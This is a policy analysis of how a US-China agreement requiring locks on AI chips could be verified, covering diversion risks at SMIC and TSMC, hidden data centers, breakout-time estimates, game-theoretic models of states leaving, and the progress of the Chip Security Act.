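| Installing chips | The registry, compared with serial numbers and power use on site | The same |

Epoch AI already does a rough version of this from public information. It estimates the supply of logic wafers, packaging and memory, then works out how much of each should have gone into the chips known to have been sold, allowing for the time between production and sale. Inspectors with access to company records could do it far more precisely.

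### Where Ascends could go missing

Suppose SMIC makes 1,000 wafers for the Ascend 950. About 140 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the batch has about 140,000 dies. If 45% of them work, Huawei gets about 63,000 good dies, enough for about 31,500 chips at two dies each.

SMIC could make extra wafers of AI chips and record them as an order for phone chips. Huawei's Ascend line needs at most a third of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its capacity for them. Inspectors would therefore have to check every advanced product that SMIC makes, including those for Huawei's competitors.

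Lying about yield would be simpler. If 50% of the dies worked but SMIC reported 45%, it could divert 7,000 good dies from this batch, enough for 3,500 chips. The same lie would hide about 170,000 chips if applied to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the rejected dies, test some of them and watch workers destroy them all.

Counting memory is a better check for now, because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If inspectors could count the stacks leaving CXMT, they could limit the number of hidden 950DTs even if SMIC lied about its dies. But they would first have to measure Huawei's stockpile of foreign HBM, and smugglers could add to it. The check is also weaker for the 950PR, whose slower memory is less scarce. Epoch AI expects memory to become less of a limit for Huawei by 2028, so the check would be less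 useful for an agreement signed then.

A dishonest manager at the packaging plant could report good chips as failures. The server factory is easier to check if a joint plant supplies the locks, because both governments would know how many locks it had delivered. If 31,500 chips went in and 30,000 boards with locks came out, inspectors would ask to see the other 1,500 chips.

All these comparisons are harder because an Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished package. Chips from wafers that SMIC started in January might not appear in the registry until autumn. Inspectors could find discrepancies earlier by counting the unfinished stock at each stage of production.

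Beijing could also order all the companies to make their records match. Inspectors would therefore need evidence from outside those records, such as their own counts at the factory doors, the fab's electricity use, foreign suppliers' sales or an informant.

### Where TSMC's chips could go missing

An unlocked batch for a secret American project would leave written records in several countries as well as witnesses. Most of the memory would pass through customs on its way from South Korea to Taiwan. TSMC and the memory makers also publish financial results, so they would have to report the sales or disguise them.

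Chips are harder to trace after they leave TSMC. Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro build them into machines, which may then pass through a distributor and several resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes tracing a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records to the final data center. It rates the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high but that of these document checks as low, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies.

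Comparing records can expose gaps, as it did with Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Customs records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

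Inspectors can also be deceived during site visits. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already sent to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs that someone has changed the labels.

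These smugglers were private actors breaking American rules. A government hiding its own chips could classify the shipments and keep inspectors out. China would therefore learn more from comparing TSMC's output with the registry than from following paperwork inside the United States.

### Whether a concentrated supply chain can be controlled

Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about production because TSMC, ASML and the three leading memory makers dominate their markets. They would track every new chip from the fab to its data center and stop production at any fab that inspectors could not track.

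An Ascend with SMIC dies and CXMT memory bypasses all of these companies except ASML, whose older machines are already in China.

Part of the argument still holds, because China's own production is concentrated too. A handful of fabs and memory plants make the important parts, and these plants are too large to hide easily. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab making frontier AI chips could not be kept secret today, because it would be too big and complex. This probably applies at least as strongly to China, since SMIC needs more exposures for its finest patterns. American inspectors would know which factories to visit, and would mainly look for secret production inside known fabs.

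Other governments lose the power to stop production when China makes its own chips. If TSMC refused to admit inspectors, Taiwan's government could close the production line, and the United States could press both. If SMIC refused, only Beijing could close the line. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they have not modeled how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main difficulty here.

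One proposal is to track chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Inspectors could list every lithography machine in a fab and estimate the most wafers the fab could process in a month. ASML's sales records would help, but they would not include machines from Chinese toolmakers such as SiCarrier. According to SemiAnalysis, export controls do not cover all of Huawei's new fabs, so foreign toolmakers may also have records of legal sales to some of them. These sales records will become less useful as Chinese tools replace imported ones.

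### Limits on production

A lock agreement would let factories make as many chips as they liked, provided every chip had a lock. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter treaty that would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring was missing or infeasible, and its governing council could cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year. The cap would leave room to replace old chips and for some growth, but would stop a state from building up a large stock before it left the agreement.

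Any sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even within one country, would also need the council's approval. The council would start with only the United States and China as members and decide by consensus, so Washington could stop SiCarrier from supplying SMIC. If the treaty applied to Taiwan, Beijing could stop ASML from supplying TSMC.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several possible rules for fabs, including a maximum number of chips, a list of authorized designs and a complete shutdown. Inspectors could verify a shutdown largely from satellite images and electricity use. Rules that cost the chipmakers less are harder to verify. Inspectors would have to count chips to verify a cap, and both count chips and examine the designs to verify that every chip has a lock.

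Scher and colleagues think monitoring would have little effect on non-AI chips, because AI chips are easy to recognize by their large amount of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The amount of HBM may not be a usable sign for the Ascend 950PR.

The two governments would also struggle to agree on a cap. Freezing Nvidia's and Huawei's output at their 2026 levels would preserve the American lead, so China would probably refuse. An equal cap at Huawei's level would cut Nvidia's output by 96%. Scher and colleagues leave the number to the council, where either government could block it.

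### Finding hidden data centers

Chips that escape these checks still need a building, electricity and cooling. Satellites reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain. A 10-megawatt site, with roughly 10,000 H100s, needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

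The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier identified every data center above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Four sites are too few to establish a firm limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller data centers.

Nobody was trying to hide Clymer's data centers, but a state could put one inside a factory or next to an aluminum smelter, where a large, steady demand for power would look normal. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out actively concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

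Ascend sites should be somewhat easier to find than Nvidia sites with the same computing power, because they use more electricity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. At that ratio, a 10-megawatt Ascend site would have about 4,800 H100-equivalents, half as many as an H100 site using the same power. Huawei's newer chips may narrow this gap.

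Horinger also shows how much outsiders can learn about a large site. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public sources to estimate that the campus could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment. The images show villages cleared to make room for data centers. But Epoch AI had to combine images like these with company disclosures and information on chip supplies to estimate the computing power inside, and satellite images can't show whether a chip has a lock.

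News reports can also reveal large projects. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with a data center that DeepSeek was still building. Chinese media also publish regional totals for computing capacity, which inspectors could compare with China's declaration. People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026. That would equal about 370,000 H100s if measured at 16-bit precision, or half as many at 8-bit, so the two sides would have to agree on a unit. These totals would presumably leave out secret military projects.

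Small sites matter because developers can connect them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing on chips instead of buildings, partly because advances in distributed training will let many data centers work as one. Ten 1-megawatt sites could together hold as many H100s as a single larger site that satellites would probably find.

Insiders may notice violations that satellites miss. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests rewarding whistleblowers and offering them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An SMIC engineer who knew about a diverted batch of chips would take a much greater risk by reporting it than an American does by reporting fraud, so asylum might matter more than the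 money.

A state that found a suspicious address would want to send inspectors quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever demanded one, as Scher notes, so it is unclear how well such inspections would work against a major power.

### What inspectors would learn

Almost all these checks would work better if inspectors could see more, but states have good reasons to limit what inspectors see. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security. An agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but the same monitoring can show a rival where a state is weak and how to attack it. The two sides can agree only if each can safely give enough access to reveal cheating.

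Even a minimal inspection of SMIC would reveal a lot. Inspectors looking for Ascend wafers disguised as phone chips would need to see records for all advanced production, including any military orders. They would also see which imported machines SMIC depends on most. A registry adds a military risk because the other side could use it to decide where to strike. Scher and colleagues see this vulnerability as an advantage. They want states to gather their chips in fewer places, partly because that makes the chips easier to disable if someone breaks the agreement.

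Chinese inspectors in Taiwan would raise even greater concerns. They could see how TSMC achieves the density and yield that SMIC cannot match. Beijing also claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. Inspectors who learned how the fabs get their power, water and spare parts could help China sabotage them, or run them after an invasion. Taiwan would bear most of this risk for an agreement between two other governments.

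Scher and colleagues point to Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a possible model. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Staff from neutral countries could inspect TSMC in a similar way and report only the number of wafers and whether the designs included locks. China would have to trust their reports, and the United States would probably demand more than such reports at SMIC.

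Inspectors could also stay outside the factory. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of former missile plants and could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to sneak out. A person can lift a standard carrier of 25 wafers, enough for nearly 800 Ascend 950s in the example above. Inspectors would have to search everything that left the fab, and still could not tell an Ascend wafer from a phone-chip wafer without examining it.

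China might be able to check for unregistered chips without entering TSMC. Its inspectors could count HBM stacks as they left the factories in South Korea and compare the total with the chips in the registry. If each Nvidia chip used eight stacks, then 8 million stacks, after subtracting losses and sales to other buyers, should correspond to about a million registered chips. The inspectors would also have to watch Micron, an American company whose memory Washington could use for a secret batch. The United States has no similar place outside China to count parts for Ascends.

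## Calculating whether either side would gain by leaving

Even a well-inspected agreement lasts only as long as both governments prefer staying to leaving. Each would want to know how soon it could have enough unlocked chips to matter if it left, and whether it would gain more from the race that followed than from the agreement.

### How long a breakout would take

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of a state's breakout time:

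Breakout time = (computing power needed − computing power hidden) ÷ monthly output of unlocked chips + delay

The amounts have to be in H100-equivalents, because one Nvidia chip can do the work of several Ascends. The delay runs from the day a factory starts its first unlocked wafers to the day the finished chips are running in a data center.

How much computing power is "important" is a matter of judgment, but a million H100-equivalents is a reasonable starting point. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a lab with that many could simultaneously do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

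An Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer to finished package, while TSMC takes about three on a comparable process. Nvidia's newest chips use finer processes and may take longer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* assumes that another three months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. The total delay from wafer to first use is therefore about 11 months for China and 6 for the United States.

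China's output is harder to estimate. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. The low case therefore assumes that China has no HBM, foreign or domestic, and that Huawei makes only the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs it planned for 2026, which use slower memory. The middle case is Epoch AI's estimate of everything Huawei will make in 2026, although some of those chips use foreign memory that will run out. The high case is McGuire's deliberately generous forecast for 2027 of 4 million Ascend 950s a year.

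The low American case is half of Nvidia's 2026 output. The high case is all of it plus Google's TPU chips, at the 2 million H100-equivalents a quarter that Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the breakout time in months for each case, depending on how many H100-equivalents the state has hidden.

| Case | H100-equivalents a month | None hidden | 290,000 hidden | 660,000 hidden |
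|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, low | 31,000 | 43 | 34 | 22 |
| China, middle | 73,000 | 25 | 21 | 16 |
| China, high | 167,000 | 17 | 15 | 13 |
| United States, low | 960,000 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| United States, high | 2,600,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Almost all of the American time is delay, because at its 2026 rate Nvidia's supply chain makes a million H100-equivalents in about 16 days, while Huawei's needs nearly 14 months. Including other Chinese chip designers changes this only slightly. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that all Chinese vendors together will ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026. If these are as fast as an Ascend 950 on average, China's middle case falls from 25 months to 22.

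A higher target widens the difference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The United States could reach 4 million in about eight months with Nvidia's output alone, while China would need about five and a half years in the middle case.

The hidden amounts in the table are Epoch AI's low and middle estimates of the computing power smuggled into China. If Beijing could leave the high estimate, 1.6 million, out of its declaration, it could reach the target without making any new chips. But hiding the smuggled chips would be difficult. If 660,000 of them were H100s and China kept every site below 10 megawatts, the size at which satellites reliably find data centers, it would need at least 66 secret sites.

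A departing state would also need somewhere to put the new chips. Three months may be enough if it removes the locked chips from its existing data centers, but new buildings would take longer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites about 4 months as the fastest completion of a frontier data center so far, and 12 months as the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one. China could build while its wafers were in production, so its estimate would hardly change, but the American estimate could rise to about a year.

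### If Taiwan or the Netherlands withheld help

The American figures assume that TSMC makes the unlocked chips. If Taiwan's government refused, the United States would have only the chips it could make and package elsewhere. No good public figure exists for how many finished AI chips that would be, so any share is an assumption.

If the United States kept 10% of Nvidia's 2026 output, its breakout time would rise from about 6.5 months to 11. With 5%, it would be 16 months, and with 1%, nearly five years. If the United States kept less than about 3%, its breakout time would be longer than China's 25 months. Which of these shares is most realistic may depend on packaging, since Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at comparable scale or yield. South Korea could cause similar delays by withholding memory, but only after American companies had used up their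 stocks.

Although Taiwan relies on American protection, a lock agreement could give it a reason to refuse, especially if China treated the manufacture of unlocked chips as a hostile act. China could also try to stop the shipments itself.

The Netherlands has much less influence over a quick breakout. TSMC could print enough wafers in only about two weeks with the machines it already owns. If a lack of parts after a Dutch cutoff reduced its output by 5% each month, the first million H100-equivalents would still arrive on time, and 4 million would be a few days late.

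A Dutch cutoff wouldn't stop China quickly either. Huawei needs at most a third of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, and Beijing could give Huawei's chips priority. If SMIC's capacity also fell by 5% a month, it would reach a third of its starting level after about 21 months. Memory factories need parts too, so the cutoff might affect Huawei sooner. Still, ASML matters most in a race that lasts for years.

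### How gradual an exit would be

If China left while producing chips at its 2026 rate, the calculation would support Aarne and Petrie's argument that a state returning to unlocked production gives others time to react. Suppose China leaves openly on January 1 and has hidden no chips. The United States stops signing licenses, and China's locked chips stop working as their last licenses expire. The first unlocked Ascends come into use in December, and China reaches a million H100-equivalents more than a year after that. If the United States also restarts unlocked production in January, it reaches a million by mid-July.

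The argument is much less reassuring for China. If the United States leaves on January 1, it still reaches a million by mid-July, while China needs about two years even if it responds the same day. China would have time to notice but not to catch up by making chips, so it would have to react in some other way, such as restricting rare earth exports or putting pressure on Taiwan. The danger to Taiwan is serious because cutting off its factories is the one step that could make the American breakout slower than the Chinese one.

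Hidden chips make an exit much less gradual. Once both sides have stopped renewing licenses, hidden chips may be the only large supply still running. If China had 660,000 hidden H100-equivalents and the United States had none, China would have more working AI chips than the United States for about six months. This advantage would not depend on how many chips SMIC can make.

A lock in the die itself would give both sides more warning than one that server factories add to the circuit board. If the lock is on the board, Beijing could leave every chip already in production unlocked by telling the factories to stop adding it. The only delay would be the three months it takes to put the chips to work. China's breakout time would fall from 25 months to 17, and the American time would fall to about 3.5 months.

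Exits will also become faster as China's production grows. In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes at least a million H100-equivalents a month, so China's breakout time would be about 12 months, nearly all of it delay. A million may matter less by then, because a state that wants to match the leading labs has to aim for a rising number. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, since they let a state do more with the same chips.

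Treaty drafters try to slow exits with notice periods. Finke recommends four months, based on how quickly a state outside the agreement could build a data center. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing state would help others ensure that it could not develop dangerous AI afterwards. Chips take three months to go from wafer to package, so TSMC could finish a batch of unlocked chips within a four-month notice period, before the United States had formally left. The agreement would therefore have to forbid making unlocked chips until the notice period ended.

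### A model of staying and leaving

Breakout time measures how quickly a state could leave. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to study whether it would want to. Two states have an agreement, and each can stay in it or secretly break it. Once one finds out that the other has cheated, it leaves too, and they race until one wins or the race ends in catastrophe.

The model uses four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value of an agreement that both sides keep, and is set at 1.
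- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race. If it is 1.5, a state values winning half as much again as keeping the agreement.
- **P(doom)** is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or losing control of AI.
- **P(W|D)** is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A state that leaves first has an expected payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), which is the value of winning times the chance of avoiding catastrophe times the chance of winning. If this payoff is below 1, the state is better off staying.

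Aarne and Petrie's example uses a U(W) of 1.5 and a P(doom) of 10%. A state would stay if its chance of winning after leaving was below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), which is about 0.74. They think a good monitoring system could probably detect cheating quickly enough to keep the chance below this threshold.

Neither input has much evidence behind it. The 1.5 is a compromise between two kinds of state. Winning might be worth 2 to 10 to a state that wants every additional resource as much as the last, but it would be worth close to 1 to a state that is mostly content with what it has. The 10% draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie double the 5% because the survey did not ask about a world without international coordination, and because a great-power war would also count.

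The paper states that staying is stable regardless of the chance of winning when P(doom) is above 1/U(W), but the correct threshold is 1 − 1/U(W). A state certain to win scores U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) by leaving, which falls below 1 only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/U(W). The threshold is therefore 33%, not 67%, if winning is worth 1.5, and 67%, not 33%, if winning is worth 3. If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 40%, a state certain to win would score 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and leave, although the agreement would be stable under the published rule. This slip does not affect the 0.74 figure.

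The next table shows the chance of winning above which a state would leave.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 20% risk | 40% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% | Never leaves |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% | 56% |

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 20% or less, at least one side would always leave, because one side must have at least a 50% chance of winning.

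### When one side is ahead

The model treats both states as equally strong once they have an agreement, which is a poor description of the United States and China. Suppose winning is still worth 1.5 to each and the risk is still 10%. A state with a 60% chance of winning after leaving would score 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, so it would stay. A state with an 80% chance would score 1.08 and leave, and the agreement needs both states to stay.

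A state's chance of winning after it leaves depends on how strong it already was and how much it gains by moving first. Suppose the leader would win half the time if both sides left on the same day. Leaving first could then add up to 24 percentage points without taking its chance past the 74% limit. If the leader would win 70% of the time when both left together, a head start worth just over 4 points would be enough to make it leave. At 80%, it would leave even without a head start.

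A weaker rival would need a much bigger advantage from leaving first. If it would win an even race only 30% of the time, leaving first would have to raise its chance of winning by more than 44 percentage points. Ordinary Ascend production would be unlikely to provide that, since the leader would have months to respond. A large hidden supply of chips might, particularly if the rival could also stop the leader's locked chips by refusing to sign. The agreement can therefore break down if the leader is far ahead or if the rival has enough hidden chips.

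Nobody can calculate the real American chance of winning. Epoch AI puts the American share of AI computing power at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%. If each country's chance of winning were proportional to its share, the United States would win about 88% of the time and score 1.19. But Finke, writing in mid-2026, put American models only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an advantage in chips does not produce an equally large advantage in AI.

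A greater fear of catastrophe could keep even a strong leader in the agreement. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. This holds if the risk of catastrophe is above about 17%, but not at the 10% in their main example. With an 88% chance of winning, the risk would have to be above 24%. Each government's decision depends on its own estimate of the risk. If Beijing puts it at 30% and Washington puts it at 5%, Washington may leave an agreement that would look safe based on Beijing's estimate.

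The weaker side could also offer concessions, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. The leader with an 80% chance of winning by leaving first would stay if the agreement were worth more than 1.08 to it. Suppose China gives the United States something worth 0.1 to each side, so the agreement is worth 1.1 to the United States and 0.9 to China. The United States would stay, and China would too unless it had more than a 67% chance of winning by leaving first.

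If concessions can transfer value this smoothly, they can make up for any lead, but not for a large advantage from moving first. The agreement is worth 2 in total, so it can satisfy both sides only if their scores for leaving add up to less than 2. When moving first is worth the same to each side, the scores stay below that total as long as moving first adds less than about 24 points, however unequal the two sides are. Detecting cheating quickly therefore matters just as much when China has made concessions.

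Some concessions would defeat their own purpose. For example, letting the United States run many more chips than China would make staying more attractive to the United States, but it would also improve its chance of winning if it left. Trade concessions would have less of this problem, though China would worry that the United States might accept them and then leave.

### Verification or binding rules

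Aarne and Petrie lean towards verification over binding rules partly because a verification agreement is so easy to leave. If the United States caught China cheating, all American chips would still work, and the United States could immediately use them for anything. China would gain little by moving first, so its chance of winning would barely change.

Under binding rules, a state that secretly unlocked its own chips would have a longer head start, because the other side might need months to unlock or replace its chips. In the worst case, the cheater would have found a software flaw that let it unlock all its chips at once.

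Under verification, both sides would have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could switch immediately to forbidden uses if the agreement collapsed. The race that followed might be faster and more dangerous. In the model, that would make leaving less attractive, but it would also make a collapse worse.

Aarne and Petrie describe one case that favors binding rules, in which a state might be able to gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, before anyone could respond. If verification worked in nearly real time, the state would have to do either within hours. They did not consider this particularly plausible in 2025.

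Their argument is convincing for two states of similar strength. For an unequal pair, verification mostly restrains the weaker side. China could not expect to gain much by cheating, but the United States could leave whenever it liked and immediately use all its chips, which are far more numerous and faster than China's. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, a verification agreement would not change its score of 1.08.

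Licenses that need China's signature would give the United States a breakout time of about six months, compared with none under verification. If losing its chips for those months lowered its chance of winning from 80% to 70%, its score would fall to 0.95 and it would stay. But the licenses would also increase China's gain from secretly breaking its own locks or hiding chips. The choice between locks and verification alone therefore depends on whether the greater danger is the United States leaving, which China risks more under verification alone, or China cheating, which the United States risks more under locks.

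### Changing the model's assumptions

Several of the model's simplifications make agreements look more stable than they probably are. The most obvious is treating losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, a state would stay in the agreement only if its chance of winning were 61% or lower, rather than 74% or lower.

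In the model, a state that stays also receives the full value of the agreement. In practice, the state has to consider that the other side may leave first. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of that, and that the other side would then win 70% of the time, staying is worth 0.88 instead of 1, and the limit falls from 74% to 65%. Distrust can therefore lead a state to leave an agreement that both sides would prefer to keep.

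A side with a large lead might also be able to reduce the risk of catastrophe. With an 80% chance of winning and a 20% risk of catastrophe, it would score 0.96 and stay. But if its lead let it slow down and work more carefully, it might cut the risk to 10%, which would raise its score to 1.08 and make leaving worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie recognize this problem but think it matters little in the cases that interest them most. It matters more when one side produces about 25 times as much computing power per year as the other.

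The calculation also assumes that nothing changes over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries stop developing more capable AI for 36 months but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind. Most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and that spread slows as the gap narrows, so a follower that cheated at the start would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that waited a year before cheating would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would need 5.7 months.

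The shorter this window is, the more the countries have to spend on monitoring. Gan assumes that each country values the agreement at 2.5, winning by cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. Because getting caught leads to the open race, a 32% chance of catching cheating in time is enough to deter it. But each country will pay for monitoring only up to the 1.5 it gains from the agreement over an open race. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the window has to be at least 6.9 months, so the agreement lasts until about month 19. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until about month 32, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin.

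These values are illustrative, and Gan does not present the dates as forecasts. The mechanism would apply to locks as well. China's labs could be just as far behind in 2030 as in 2026, while the growth of its chip industry left the United States less time each year to respond to an exit. A long agreement would need detection to get faster each year, or limits on chip production.

Gan's model also differs on which side would leave. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the agreement is worth the same to both sides, so the leader is the one with a reason to leave. In Gan's, the agreement preserves the leader's advantage, and the follower is more tempted to cheat when that advantage is large. If the leader would have 60% of the control after an open race instead of half, the agreement lasts only until about month 3. The United States may therefore leave if the terms are equal, but preserving its lead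 may drive away China.

Finally, Aarne and Petrie assume that a state will always join the race once it catches the other side cheating, so a higher risk of catastrophe makes their agreement more stable. In Gan's model, a higher risk can make the agreement less stable. If a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than race, even after it catches the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so the threat of a race does not deter it, however good the monitoring is. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and the agreement can then last until about month 10.

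Refusing to renew the licenses of China's locked chips would be a safer response than racing, so that threat is easier to believe. But a state planning to leave would try to have as many unlocked chips as possible.

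## How governments and chipmakers have responded to locks

Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems to have taken a public position on reciprocal locks. Since 2025 they have argued instead about American control over exported American chips. Congress is close to requiring checks on where those chips are. Nvidia says its chips should never contain a remote off-switch, and Chinese regulators have demanded proof that they don't already contain one.

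Much of the dispute comes from a fear that location checks, which leave a chip running, will turn into remote shut-offs. Both differ from a lock that a state accepts on the chips in its own data centers.

### How the Chip Security Act became milder

In May 2025, eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act after reports that smugglers were taking controlled AI chips into China, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). As introduced, Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible signs that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, or that someone had tampered with its location check.

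That text could have led to a lock on exported chips. Commerce would have had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to check what work a chip was doing and to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Slowing a smuggled chip down or switching it off would fit that description. If Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require it within another two years.

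Lawmakers then weakened the bill in stages. By July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let an American company satisfy the requirement by certifying that it still controlled all its chips. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June, the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered another version as an amendment to the House defense bill. The table compares the three main texts, relying on Rehman's quotations for the March version.

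| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What counts as a check | Location verification | Inspections, company attestations, location pings or other methods | The same |
| How far the duty goes | All covered exports | As far as practicable | As far as Commerce's own recommendations support |
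| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required | Required | Optional |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

Rehman suspects that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines, and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the act passes. If it passes this month, they would become mandatory around the end of 2030.

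Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) no longer lists changes to a chip's functionality among the methods to study. It also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Commerce therefore could not claim that Congress had ordered it to install a lock, though the text stops short of a ban. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an earlier draft put off slowing chips down until after a feasibility study and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

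The amendment covers chips and computers for data centers if they are already under export controls. It applies when someone exports them, re-exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country, and it does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. It also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so companies could comply with software and firmware. The act would therefore do little to bring guarantee processors into production.

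Commerce could also keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. But it would cover only chips abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about the chips in the United States, which provide most AI computing power and probably worry China most.

The amendment's check on exports is mild, but lawmakers still included a waiver in case buyers could get enough unchecked chips elsewhere, a version of the problem that Huawei poses for reciprocal locks. Commerce would have to compare American chips with foreign ones every year. It could waive the act's requirements if the checks unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if foreign chips without such checks were in large enough supply and export controls could not deal with that supply. It would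 have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Huawei cannot yet meet demand inside China, so a waiver on these grounds seems unlikely soon.

### Where the bill stands

Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that in July 2026 the act was set to become part of the Senate's annual defense bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales, and the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment.

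Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to including all three measures in the defense bill. He signaled his support for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law, though its final wording may differ from the June amendment.

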